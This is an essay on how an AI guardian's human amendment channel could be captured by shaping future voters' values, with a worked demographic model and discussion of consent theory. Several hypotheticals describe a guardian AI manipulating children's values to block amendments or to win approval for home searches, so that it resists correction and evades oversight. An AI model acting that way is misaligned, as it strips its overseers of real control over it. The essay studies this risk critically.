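# Shaping Future Generations' Values to Capture the Amendment Process of an AI Guardian

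## What an AI guardian is and how its amenders could be shaped

An AI guardian is an AI system with lasting power to enforce a set of rules on everyone, including its makers. Its mandate consists of those rules and the limits on how it may enforce them. Nobody has built one, but writers on the long-run future have discussed versions of the idea since at least 2001, mostly as a way to stop a person or group from using a technology that could do severe harm to everyone else. Because the rules might turn out to be wrong, a sensible design would include an amendment channel, a fixed procedure through which people can change the mandate. The guardian would obey no other procedure for changing it. The people whose votes or decisions count in that procedure are its amenders.

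Amenders grow old and die, and today's children replace them. Someone who shapes those children's values could therefore win an amendment a few decades later without bribing, threatening or lying to any voter. This strategy is slow capture, and it produces cultivated consent, which is sincere agreement from people whose values someone shaped to secure it.

Generations differ from their parents anyway, though, and some changes in values are legitimate, meaning that the new wishes have full authority. The disagreement is over which ones. Some people hold that sincere consent is enough, wherever it came from. Others think consent counts only if people formed the values behind it in the right way. A third view is that no upbringing is neutral, so control over it should be divided. Others would judge the change itself, regardless of the upbringing.

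### Early proposals

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the AI safety theorist Yudkowsky described a guardian of sorts called the Sysop, a single AI that acts as the underlying operating system for the whole solar system. Communities could live under almost any local rules they liked, but the Sysop would intervene if someone tried to create and abuse another sentient being. Yudkowsky reasoned that if every community ran its own superintelligent AI, one of them would eventually be an aggressor. Perfect defences would not help much either, since a ruling class could torture its subjects behind them and no outsider could get in. He offered the Sysop as a guess about what a benevolent AI would choose, and said that the case for it would fail if these worries proved unfounded.

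The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) gave a fuller design in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He imagined a system somewhat more intelligent than humans, connected to worldwide surveillance and in command of a large force of robots. Its programmed goals would include preventing technologies that threaten its work, helping to abolish disease and scarcity, and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals and from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

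The argument for building an AI Nanny has five premises. Nobody can halt the advance of technology. As it advances, people with less skill and money can do more damage. Humans will become less and less able to monitor what everyone is building. A Nanny is easier to build than an AI that could safely carry humanity through the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding. The last premise is a value judgement that permanently restraining technology would be bad. The AI is therefore meant to be temporary, like a nanny who leaves once the children have grown up. Goertzel's journal paper of the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allowed for a version that holds off the Singularity forever.

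The premise about difficulty is the weakest. According to the summary on GreaterWrong, a mirror of a rationalist forum, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of making any powerful AI friendly. If they are right, a safe Nanny would not be much easier to build than a friendly AI, though it could still be worth having.

Goertzel also answered a list of complaints, and one answer shows why a guardian needs an amendment channel. The complaint was that somebody might spot a fatal flaw just after the system starts, when nobody can undo the mistake. Goertzel replied only "Oops." The essay does a little better elsewhere, where it gives the Nanny a goal of staying open to suggestions that it has misread its instructions, but Goertzel conceded that it might misread that goal as well. Under this design the machine decides whether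 the humans are right, and an amendment channel would give that decision to the humans.

It also makes human opinion far more valuable to anyone who wants to change the rules. This was already true of the Nanny, to a small degree. If the Nanny may not do what a strong majority would oppose, then what it may do depends on what majorities oppose at the time, and the adult population turns over about three times in 200 years. Goertzel mentions in passing that the robots under the Nanny's control include teacher robots.

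### Stable against everything except the voters

Goertzel called his figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution run by AI could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the paper as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It has three steps.

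The institution first has to preserve its goals. Writing does this badly because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. A stored AI mind that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant could answer such questions. Error-correcting codes and copies in many places would keep it intact, since the chance that random damage corrupts most copies falls exponentially as their number grows.

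The institution must then keep acting on those goals. Institutions today have to hire humans, who have desires of their own. AGI systems could do all the work instead, and the institution could test them in simulated crises, read their internal computations and compare them with freshly reloaded copies of the original. Finally, the institution must survive its enemies. With unchallenged military and economic power, and with loyal AI systems that outnumber the humans, it could watch for anyone building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power and stop them early.

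Finnveden and colleagues regard the steps about storage and defence as solid. They are less sure of the middle step, because AI systems have to keep learning and no one can yet rule out every way that learning might shift their goals. They also claim only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build one. Even so, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if no alien civilisation interferes.

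History looks like strong evidence against this, since no regime has lasted anything like so long. They reply that regimes fell to particular causes, and that AGI could remove each of them. A world government would have no foreign powers to invade it, and loyal machines would not change sides as soldiers did. New technologies favoured new values, but that would stop mattering once one side was too far ahead for any invention to close the gap. Values also changed when leaders died and their successors thought differently, and when new generations of voters brought new views to democracies. AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop humans from ageing too. The result could be value lock-in, in which the values that govern society become very unlikely to change.

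*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, outlines how a guardian could be built. A dominant power would write a constitution, train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, give that AGI control over the police and the army, and store copies of the AGI in many places. The constitution could then remain in force indefinitely.

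A guardian need not prevent all change. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. They add that an institution able to prevent any revolution could still let its population change the system by voting. This is the most attractive form of guardian, and probably the one that most people would agree to live under. But someone who wants different rules cannot get them by invasion, sabotage or a coup, or by waiting for the guardian's goals to drift. The only remaining route is the vote, which depends on what the voters value.

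The same authors note that authoritarian governments restrict ideas because a hostile population can bring them down. An institution with loyal machines would have little reason to do this, they say, since the population could not threaten it whatever people believed. That is right as long as the people have no binding vote. If an amendment channel gives them one, their beliefs become the one thing that can still change the rules, and the institution has a reason to restrict ideas.

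### Bought, coerced, faked and feigned consent

Most ways of corrupting a vote leave the voter's own opinion alone. Vote buying in Moldova was an attack of this kind on an actual amendment process, the October 2024 referendum on writing the goal of European Union membership into the constitution. According to the police account in DW's *Moldovan Police explain how Russia meddled in recent polls* (2024), a network linked to the fugitive businessman Ilan Shor had drawn in about 138,000 people, who could earn around €100 for voting against the amendment or for a pro-Russian candidate in the presidential election on the same day. *Moldova votes to amend constitution with clause on European Union membership* (Moody, 2024) reports that the amendment still passed, by less than one percentage point.

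The buyers in Moldova faced the same problem as all vote buyers, which is that people can take the money and then vote as they please. So voters photographed their ballot papers in the booth, and local coordinators checked that they had voted as promised. Coercion has the same problem, because a threat works only if the person making it can find out how the other person voted. A secret ballot therefore helps against both buying and coercion, but it does nothing against slow capture. The shaper doesn't need to check the votes, because the voters' own values now lead them to vote as the shaper intended.

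Faked public input requires no real voters. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments when it repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). A campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted millions of the fake comments. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) describes a more recent case in southern California, where the regional air regulator rejected clean-air rules by 7 votes to 5 after a flood of hostile emails. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written the emails. The company behind the emails advertises itself as an AI-powered platform, though its founder told Canary Media that it had not used AI in this campaign.

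The Californian case also involved plain deception. Opponents, including the gas utility SoCalGas, described the rules as a ban on gas appliances, but according to Legal Planet they were not a ban. People who wrote in to oppose a ban were sincere but misinformed, and the remedy is to give them the facts and ask again. That remedy may not work on cultivated consent, because the voters may know exactly what the amendment does and still want it.

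From the outside, slow capture looks most like feigned agreement, because the whole population appears content in both cases. Forethought illustrates the difference with *The Handmaid's Tale*, where much of the population secretly dislikes the regime and goes along out of fear. It considers this less likely in a dictatorship after AGI. People would more probably endorse their leader because someone had designed them to, and a ruler certain of this would have no need to spy on anyone. Slow capture is a milder form of this, in which the shaper works through upbringing and democratic procedures continue. Feigned consent tends to collapse when the fear lifts, but there is no reason to expect sincere consent to do the same.

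If a vote was bought, forged or coerced, an honest investigator can find a payment, a false name, a threat, or a difference between what people say in public and in private. In a case of slow capture, the investigator would find none of these, because the wrong, if any, was done years earlier, when the voters were children.

### Who would do the shaping, and why

The shaper, the party that influences what future amenders come to value, could be the guardian itself or a human faction.

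Loyalty to its mandate would be enough to give a guardian a reason to shape its amenders' values. Goertzel argued that an AI built to pursue fixed goals has no reason to turn selfish, and that the saying about power corrupting describes human psychology. That could well be true, but a guardian that rates every outcome by its present mandate would still count a successful amendment as a loss. Raising children to be fond of the mandate would be an easier way to avoid that loss than fighting a vote, and much less visible. The guardian could also run the same gentle programme for a century without losing interest or handing over to a successor with other ideas.

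A human faction might be a company, a church, a political party, a government or the guardian's own founders. It has the opposite difficulty, because the people who start the project may not live to see the vote. But factions have many kinds of motives, and some have long experience running schools and newspapers.

A shaper may want to loosen the rules, tighten them, or prevent any amendment from passing. A firm that would profit from a banned technology is the obvious example of the first, but a guardian could also seek to loosen the limits on its own methods of enforcement. A movement might want to tighten the rules if it thought the ban should cover neighbouring technologies as well. The vote-buyers in Moldova had something like the third aim, since they paid people to keep the constitution as it was. A guardian devoted to its mandate would naturally have this aim, which is also the hardest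 to notice because success leaves the rules unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose a guardian enforces a ban on some class of technology, and lifting the ban takes the votes of two thirds of all adults. At the start, 35% of adults want to lift it, and adults never change their minds. Each year one sixtieth of the electorate dies and is replaced by a cohort of people born in the same year who have just reached voting age. A shaper has influenced the values of these cohorts, and a share *s* of each one supports lifting the ban.

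After *t* years, *t*/60 of the electorate is new and supports the change at rate *s*, while the remainder still supports it at 35%. Adding the two groups together gives

support after *t* years = 0.35 + (*t*/60)(*s* − 0.35)

for the first 60 years. After that the original voters are all gone and support stays at *s*. Setting support equal to two thirds and solving for *t* gives *t* = 19/(*s* − 0.35).

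If *s* is 85%, the amendment to lift the ban passes after 38 years. If *s* is 70%, it takes about 54 years. At 60% the amendment never passes, because even an electorate made up entirely of shaped voters falls short of two thirds support. With *s* at 85%, support rises by about 0.8 of a percentage point a year, which would be hard to detect in one year's opinion poll. Even if every new voter supported the change, it would take 29 years to pass.

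Several of the assumptions favor the shaper. The model assumes that the first cohort is fully shaped when it enters the electorate, although those voters were 17 when the project began, and that no rival pushes the other way. Other assumptions could slow the shaper down or speed it up. For instance, the model treats the voters who die as no different from the rest. If instead 20% of the older half of the electorate and 50% of the younger half support the change, an 85% shaper needs only 29 years, because the voters who die first are mostly opponents. The table shows how long the amendment takes when one assumption changes at a time.

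| What changes | *s* = 85% | *s* = 70% | *s* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the basic case) | 38 years | 54 years | never |
| A simple majority is enough | 18 years | 26 years | 36 years |
| Shaping takes 18 years of childhood to reach full effect | 47 years | 64 years | never |
| Adults vote for 120 years instead of 60 | 76 years | 109 years | never |
| Nobody dies, but births continue | 104 years | 570 years | never |
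| Each year 1 in 100 opponents comes round | 27 years | 36 years | 49 years |
| Each year 1 in 100 supporters drops away | never | never | never |

Longer lives would slow the change in support, and if people stopped both dying and having children, support would stay at 35% permanently. Forethought says death naturally limits how long any set of values persists, and cites Max Planck's view that science advances as older generations die off. If people lived for centuries, slow capture would be much harder, but so would learning from younger generations. It is unclear how much ageing matters in practice. Finnveden and colleagues cite one author who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis which found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without ageing. Both sources concern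 rulers, and their conclusions may not apply to voters.

Adults who change their minds matter even more, and they can help or ruin the shaper. If 1% of opponents come round each year, even a shaper that wins only 60% of each cohort succeeds. But if 1% of supporters drop away each year and no opponents come round, support never passes about 64%, even with 85% of each new cohort on the shaper's side. The shaper therefore needs to instill values that last well into adulthood.

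The example also assumes that the electorate is human. Forethought expects that most of the beings people create after AGI will be AIs, whose preferences their makers can choose. If these AIs could vote, the shaper would not have to wait for anyone to grow up. Adding 95 AI voters, all in favour, for every 100 existing voters would pass the amendment at once.

These figures don't measure how much the shaper is responsible for, which depends on the baseline, meaning how people's values would have developed without the shaper. If cohorts would have come of age at 70% support anyway, a shaper who raises them to 85% ends the ban 16 years earlier. If they would have come of age at 60%, a shaper who raises them to 85% ends a ban that would otherwise have stood forever. A shaper who wants to keep the ban may need to change very little. Against a baseline of 70%, holding each cohort to 66% is enough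 to ensure that the amendment never passes.

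## The view that sincere consent is enough

On this view, the guardian must obey an amendment if the amenders understand it and sincerely want it, however they came to want it. Democracies already treat votes in roughly this way, and the alternatives are hard to accept, though the view may sound naive about slow capture.

### The rights of the living

Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, argued in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789) that one generation has no right to bind the next. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that people may use it while they are alive but can't control it after they die. He first imagined a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die at 55. Their debts and laws would end with them. Because real generations overlap, he then calculated how long it would take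 for half the adults alive when a law was made to die. Using French mortality tables, he arrived at 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after that time, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right."

Jefferson's view rules out a guardian that enforces its mandate forever. He wanted laws to lapse unless the living renewed them, and he thought it insufficient to let the living change them, as an amendment channel does. He argued that a power of repeal would be as good as an expiry date only if the majority could always get its way fairly. In practice, representation is unequal, factions take over the public councils and bribery corrupts them.

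In the worked example from the previous section, half the original voters are gone after 30 years. Suppose the ban lapses every 30 years unless a majority renews it. If a shaper wins 85% of each new cohort, 60% of adults want the ban gone by year 30, and it lapses eight years before an amendment could have passed. A shaper who wins only 60% of each cohort has 47.5% support in year 30 and fails, but succeeds in year 60. That shaper would never reach the two-thirds support needed for an amendment. Jefferson's remedy therefore helps anyone who wants to loosen the rules by shaping the young. He discussed factions that capture councils but did not mention children.

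Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), called the idea a great one but objected to much of it. He argued that a constitution that expired repeatedly would lose the "prejudices in its favor which antiquity inspires", which he thought useful even to the most rational government. Each deadline would also create factions and make property less secure. He added that the living inherit what the dead have built, and that if the dead borrowed money to repel an invader, it is fair to ask their descendants to help repay it.

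Madison's solution was tacit assent, the presumption that people who live under a law without objecting agree to it. He thought society could hardly do without this presumption, because majority rule itself rests on an agreement that people born later never made. Without tacit assent, a majority could not bind people who came of age until they had expressly accepted majority rule.

Neither man asked in these letters where the will of the living comes from, but both took great care over it later, when they helped to run the new University of Virginia. In *To Thomas Jefferson* (1825), Madison wrote that the law school should inculcate the "true doctrines of liberty" and that the best protection against heresy in the teaching of politics was "an Able & Orthodox Professor". A month later the university's Board of Visitors, in its *List of Sources of the Principles of American Government* (1825),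 barred the teaching of principles incompatible with those of the state and federal constitutions. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1826), Jefferson, who was 82 and would die that July, expected that within "a dozen or 20 years" most of Virginia's legislators would be "from our school".

This fits the description of slow capture fairly well, including a founder who would not live to see the vote. Jefferson would have called it education. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to William C. Jarvis* (1820), he wrote that when people seem too ignorant to control their government, the remedy is to teach them and leave the power in their hands. It would be strange to void the laws Virginia passed in the 1840s because Jefferson had hoped to educate the people who passed them.

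### Why the origin of a vote should not matter

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) defends majority authority against courts that strike down laws. He imagines a citizen who has lost a vote about rights and still thinks she was correct. She asks why those particular people got to decide and she did not, and why the ones who agreed with her did not get more weight. Waldron argues that legislators can give her decent answers, because she had the same say as everyone else in choosing them, and because majority voting gives each opinion the most weight it can have while all opinions count equally. He thinks a court of nine judges could offer her much weaker answers.

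Suppose someone wants to discount her vote because a shaper influenced her values when she was a child. She can ask Waldron's questions again, and this time the answers are worse for the objector, because nobody chooses their upbringing. Like her, the objector did not pick their first language, their parents' religion or the things they learned to find shameful.

If consent were void whenever the values behind it had been shaped, everyone's consent would be void, including that of the voters who want to keep the ban and the founders who wrote it. The ban would then have no more authority than its repeal.

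A rule that condemned only deliberate attempts to shape people's values for a vote would still cover Jefferson, who had a legislature in mind, and the many parents, churches and parties that do much the same. Condemning only some of them requires a further standard. Theories of autonomous value formation are meant to supply one, but someone would still have to apply it to actual voters.

An examiner of minds might be given the power to disqualify people whose values are not properly their own. If a shaper wins 85% of each cohort, the amendment passes after 38 years. If the examiner disqualifies every cohort the shaper reached, only people aged about 56 or over can vote that year, and nobody can vote after year 60. The examiner could instead disqualify only the people whom the shaper had changed. If 70% of each cohort would have wanted the ban lifted anyway, that means disqualifying 15 in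 every 100 new voters. But those 15 look just like the other 70 supporters, and the 70% is a guess about what would have happened without the shaper.

There would also be good reason to capture the examiner's office. In year 40 of the same example, 68.3% of adults want to lift the ban. Someone who controlled the examiner could keep the ban in place by disqualifying slightly more than one adult in 20, all supporters of lifting it. In year 36, when support is 65%, disqualifying about one adult in 40, all opponents, would pass the amendment early. A captured examiner could change the outcome much faster than a shaper, who needs decades. The guardian would probably be the best-qualified examiner, but it has its own reasons to resist amendments.

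A second examiner could check the first, but somebody raised the second examiner too. Waldron makes a similar point about courts. Unless appeals go on forever, some person or body makes the final decision, and in doing so rules on whether its own view is acceptable.

Societies already screen voters by excluding children and annulling bought votes, and they trust officials to do this even though someone could capture the officials. But other people can verify an age or a payment, whereas a second official has very little evidence for checking an examiner's finding that a woman's values are not really hers.

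Waldron assumes four conditions: democratic institutions in reasonable order, working courts, a general commitment to rights, and good-faith disagreement about what those rights are. He says his argument may not hold if any of these is missing. Someone who carefully shaped voters' values could leave all four in place, because the conditions cover how people decide and how seriously they take one another's rights, but not who taught them their values.

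The guardian's founders might reply that they bound society in advance for its own good, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Waldron rejects this argument as a defence of judicial review. He argues that binding yourself makes sense against a passing aberration, but not against a change of mind on a question where people reasonably disagree. Cultivated consent is hard to place in either category, because the founders would see it as an aberration, while the voters would think that they disagreed with their grandparents.

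### Power over what people want

The sociologist Steven Lukes gave the best-known reason for distrusting sincere agreement in a 1974 essay, which he later expanded into a book. He was answering political scientists who looked for power in open disputes. Robert Dahl had studied decisions in New Haven, found that different groups won on different issues, and concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep an issue from ever reaching a decision. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, added a third dimension of power. He argued that the most effective power prevents people from having grievances by shaping what they want.

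One of his examples comes from the economist Amartya Sen. In a survey taken in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, although women were considerably worse off than men in health and nutrition. The widows may well have been sincere. Under Madison's rule, which infers assent from the absence of dissent, they would count as content.

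Lukes's reply to his critics also answers the argument about the examiner. They complained that no researcher could prove that power had kept people silent, and he replied that power may have been at work even if nobody can show it. Similarly, the danger of a captured examiner is a good reason to count every vote, but it does not show that every vote has full authority. People who think sincere consent is enough usually want both conclusions, but have so far justified only the first.

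But Lukes defines power as affecting people against their interests, so he has to say what those interests are even when the people themselves disagree with him. The political scientist Nelson Polsby thought it plainly inappropriate for outsiders to decide what should matter to a community. Lukes admitted that talk of people's real interests could seem to provide "a paternalist licence for tyranny". His safeguard was that the people subject to the power must identify their own interests, by choosing under conditions free of that power. Ted Benton, another critic, replied that an observer still has to pick those conditions and decide how much of the power must be gone. Also, someone brought up in a wholly different way might not even be the same person.

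By 2005 Lukes accepted that his idea requires an external standpoint and that no single list of real interests will settle every dispute. These concessions are less damaging than they sound, because he wanted to explain why people submit. A person can think that power shaped a voter's wishes without wanting to cancel the vote.

He also described how to look for evidence. One way is to compare similar places, as Matthew Crenson did with two equally polluted steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against air pollution in 1949. Gary, where US Steel dominated, waited until 1962. Another way is to watch what people do when power over them relaxes, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968.

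Suppose the shaper who wins 85% of each cohort is a human faction, and its amendment passes. If sincere consent is enough, the guardian must obey. For Lukes, the answer depends on whether lifting the ban is bad for the voters. If it is, the faction exercised power over them, and if it isn't, he would call the faction's actions influence. But the voters were voting on whether lifting the ban is good for people. An official who annulled the result would be answering that question for them, which is what Polsby objected to.

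Lukes's methods would still help investigators find out what the faction had done. If it failed to reach some region, they could use that region for comparison, as Lukes uses East Chicago. Support of 85% among young people there would suggest the faction had changed very little, and support of 60% would suggest it had changed a lot.

This gets much harder if the guardian does the shaping. Suppose it blocks the amendment by keeping each cohort's support at 66% instead of 70%. No region lies outside the guardian's reach, and its power never relaxes, so investigators have neither kind of evidence. Jefferson would have objected because 66% of the living want to end a rule that still binds them, not because the guardian kept support four percentage points lower.

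### When the guardian writes the voters' wishes

Suppose a mandate forbids the guardian to search homes. The guardian thinks searches would help it enforce the ban it is responsible for, so it spends 40 years raising children to find searches reassuring, and then asks for permission. The voters sincerely agree. The amendment channel was meant to leave this decision to humans, but the guardian made it for them by shaping their values before they voted.

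Waldron's principle of equal weight is a problem for defenders of this view who rely on him. If 60% of each cohort would have supported the change anyway and the guardian raises that to 85%, then by year 38 about 16% of all adults support the change because of the guardian, which has no vote. Defenders can fairly reply that equal votes never meant equal influence, and that a popular preacher may also sway many people. But the vote is meant to restrain the guardian, which isn't true of the preacher.

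Defenders of this view have a better reply. If the guardian were not bound by votes it had shaped, it could escape any amendment by shaping the voters first and then pointing out that it had done so. A guardian should not benefit from its own interference. It should certainly obey a vote that it tried to prevent, since the voters reached their decision despite its efforts.

But this does not help with the vote on searches, which the guardian worked to bring about, or with an amendment that fails because the guardian raised people to dislike it. The voters are sincere in both cases, but defenders of the view still have to explain what the voters' agreement adds to a decision the guardian had already made.

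## The view that consent counts only if the values were formed in the right way

In the vote on home searches, the voters sincerely agree, but the guardian spent 40 years making sure that they would. Many philosophers would call this consent defective because the guardian shaped the values behind it, so those values are not the voters' own. On their view, an amendment has full authority only if the people who want it came to want it in the right way.

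This view does not require people to invent their values from nothing. John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, grants that "no person is self-made" and that outside influences help explain what everyone values. Those who hold the view hope to separate influences that preserve autonomy, meaning that people remain in charge of their own lives, from influences that do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that a usable standard of autonomy has to count most ordinary adults as autonomous, since equal political standing is often thought to depend on it. Such a standard would answer the complaint that this view makes everyone's consent void. Some philosophers have based the standard on how a value arose, and others on whether people would keep the value once they learned how it arose.

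### How the value arose

*Sour Grapes*, by the social theorist Jon Elster (1983), takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for not giving him any. Yet someone who cares only about satisfying wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that change in this way because something is out of reach.

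A guardian's ban could produce adaptive preferences without anyone setting out to shape children's values. Suppose children grow up when 35% of adults want to lift the ban and lifting it takes two thirds. Lifting the ban looks hopeless, and some of them will conclude that the forbidden technology was never worth having. A guardian that wanted to encourage this could remind every class that no amendment has ever passed. Elster's idea is much less useful against a faction that wants the ban lifted, because that faction teaches children to want something they can't have, whereas the fox in Elster's example decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour.

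Elster did not object to people knowingly adjusting their wants to their circumstances, which he called character planning. A pianist who will never fill a concert hall can learn to love playing for friends. It is hard to say how she differs from the fox. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Ben Colburn (2011) rejects three answers he finds in Elster's book. One is that the fox's change of mind is merely causal, but so is the pianist's. Another is that it is unconscious, but people also get hungry and sleepy without planning to, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy.

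The last suggestion is that the pianist's higher-order wishes, her wishes about what to want, are reshaping her lower ones. Colburn borrows a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband would rather not wash the dishes but wishes she didn't feel that way. Her reluctance seems more truly hers than her wish to be rid of it, because her upbringing produced the wish. Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that they have an explanation the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on despising the grapes if he knew why he did. This is a better account of the fox, but it doesn't cover a shaper who publishes the curriculum and explains its purpose, because that influence isn't covert.

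Under Christman's test, as Alfred Mele (1993) quotes it in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, such as drugs or hypnosis, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman puts no limit on what she may end up wanting, so a devout or obedient person can be autonomous if her desires developed in this way.

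Mele also gave the best-known reason for caring about history. In the version of his case that Taylor Cyr discusses in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*, Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher, and Beth is an equally talented colleague who prefers other pursuits and does only what she must. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he has psychologists find out what drives Ann. Neuroscientists then implant Ann's values in Beth and erase everything that competes with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and both women fully approve of their lives when they reflect on them.

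Anyone who examined only their present minds would find no relevant difference. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt was prepared to accept this, writing that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits the rest of his character, then for responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way." Many people doubt this in Beth's case, because the dean seems to have produced her devotion to committee work. If they are right, two voters can be equally sincere and reflective and still differ in a way that matters.

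The debate over cases like Beth's, however, concerns moral responsibility, and someone might deserve no blame for a vote and still be entitled to cast it. Defenders of the view therefore have to argue separately that a history which excuses people also weakens their authority.

In *The Value Change Problem* (2023), Nora Ammann applies this kind of thinking to AI systems, arguing that they should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor block legitimate ones. In her main examples, two people come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively until he comes to love the music. Elsa comes to love it only after joining a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Both end up loving the same thing, so the difference in legitimacy must lie in the process.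 Ammann judges legitimacy by the degree of self-determination, which includes whether the person could have slowed, stopped or redirected the change.

The criterion is a matter of degree, and many cases fall between Daniel and Elsa. Finley, Ammann's third example, had no interest in jazz until a recommendation algorithm showed Finley a long run of videos about it. Finley could have stopped watching, but never set out to learn anything, and the algorithm served the company's interests. Ammann finds this neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and says that legitimacy can't depend on self-determination alone. But a vote either counts or it doesn't, so anyone who applied the criterion to an amendment would have to pick a cut-off. Ammann also accepts that the criterion has a drawback. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button worked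 through a process that was legitimate for each person it changed.

Under all of these tests, consent would not count in a crude version of the search case, where the guardian leaves the children alone and alters the adults' minds the night before the vote, as the dean altered Beth's. The influence is covert, the voters would have resisted it if they had known, and they had no chance to stop it. Forty years of pleasant schooling are much harder to condemn, because parents may have read the curriculum, the children rarely objected, and every voter has had some years of adult life to reconsider.

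### Children have no earlier values to override

Beth's case is disturbing because she had a settled character and the dean destroyed it. Mele builds this into the condition he defends in *Moral Responsibility* (2025). A person is not responsible for an action if four things are true:

1. For years, his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. He was responsible for having those values.
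3. Recent manipulation, to which he did not consent, suddenly and radically changed them and made the action attractive.
4. The new values leave him unable to act otherwise, or able to do so only through other implanted values.

A voter whom the guardian taught from infancy fails to meet at least the first three conditions, because she had no long-standing values, was not responsible for any, and underwent no sudden change. Mele acknowledges that young children lack long-standing systems of values, so he does not base his argument on them.

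Mele does think that history can matter for children. He imagines Mickey, a kind little boy who has only just become capable of moral responsibility. Manipulators give him a nasty child's values overnight, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. Blaming him seems unfair. Part of Mele's explanation is that Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour, and so had played a small part in forming the values he lost. The philosopher Michael McKenna regards a child's starting values as "dumb luck" in any case and thinks that only their content matters, because some values are bad enough to impair moral agency. Mickey is the better case for those who think history matters, but a child whom the guardian begins to teach at the age of two has hardly any values of the kind Mickey lost.

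Historical tests therefore favor a shaper that starts early, which is a strange result. In the worked example, having to work through the whole of childhood lengthens the process from 38 years to 47, but the resulting voters never had earlier values for the shaper to override. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, which Sariyya Abdullayeva (2020) discusses in *Educating for Autonomy*, members of a community may choose whatever they like, but conditioning since childhood has left them wanting only what they can have. The early start does not make this less troubling to most readers.

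All upbringing gets around a child's reason, so it is hard to condemn the guardian for that alone. The educational philosopher R. S. Peters, whom Abdullayeva quotes, wrote that children must enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition." They learn to tell the truth and share their toys long before they can follow an argument for doing either. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* grants that ordinary influences may quite often bypass adults' capacity to assess their values too, and that this alone need not remove their responsibility.

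Christman's test has the same problem. A six-year-old probably would not have resisted the guardian's songs about the ban if she had thought about them, but six-year-olds resist things that are good for them, such as vegetables and bedtime, so their resistance is a poor guide to whether their values were formed in the right way. The test could instead consider whether the adult she became would have resisted, but that adult would be judging the songs after growing up on them.

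In 1980 Joel Feinberg argued that children hold some adult rights in trust. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but someone who cuts off her legs violates in advance her right to do so. By the same reasoning, Feinberg argued that a child has a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not settle her most important choices before she can make them herself. This right does not depend on the child having any values yet, because it protects the adult she will become.

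Joseph Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, thinks that Feinberg never established this right. He argues that amputating a baby's legs is wrong even without it, since babies have a right to their legs, and that amputation removes a whole capacity instead of closing off a few options. Feinberg also argued more generally that people must respect the future adult's choices now because those choices will deserve respect later. Millum replies that respecting autonomy means respecting what people decide at the time. If Amitabh agrees to lend Bailu his pen today, she may take it, even though he would refuse if she asked tomorrow.

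The content of the right to an open future is also unclear. If it requires keeping open as many options as possible, no parent can satisfy it, because time a child spends practicing the violin can't be spent on tennis. If it protects only the capacity to choose, hardly anyone disputes it. Most writers prefer something in between, a reasonable range of skills and options. Millum objects that some other moral principle must then determine what is reasonable, so the idea of an open future adds nothing. Millum's *No right to an open future* concludes that any justified claims made in the right's name rest on the child's interests or on more familiar rights.

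These criticisms are fair, but they weaken the view less here than in disputes about violin lessons, because an amendment presents a definite choice and people can say roughly what it would mean to keep that choice open. A new voter should know the best case for each side, have met people on both sides, and be able to change her mind without losing her family or her job. These conditions can be checked without reconstructing her childhood. By this standard, the guardian wrongs the children if its schools hide the arguments against searches or punish children who repeat them. If its schools teach both sides well and 85% of pupils end up in favour, it may simply have persuaded them.

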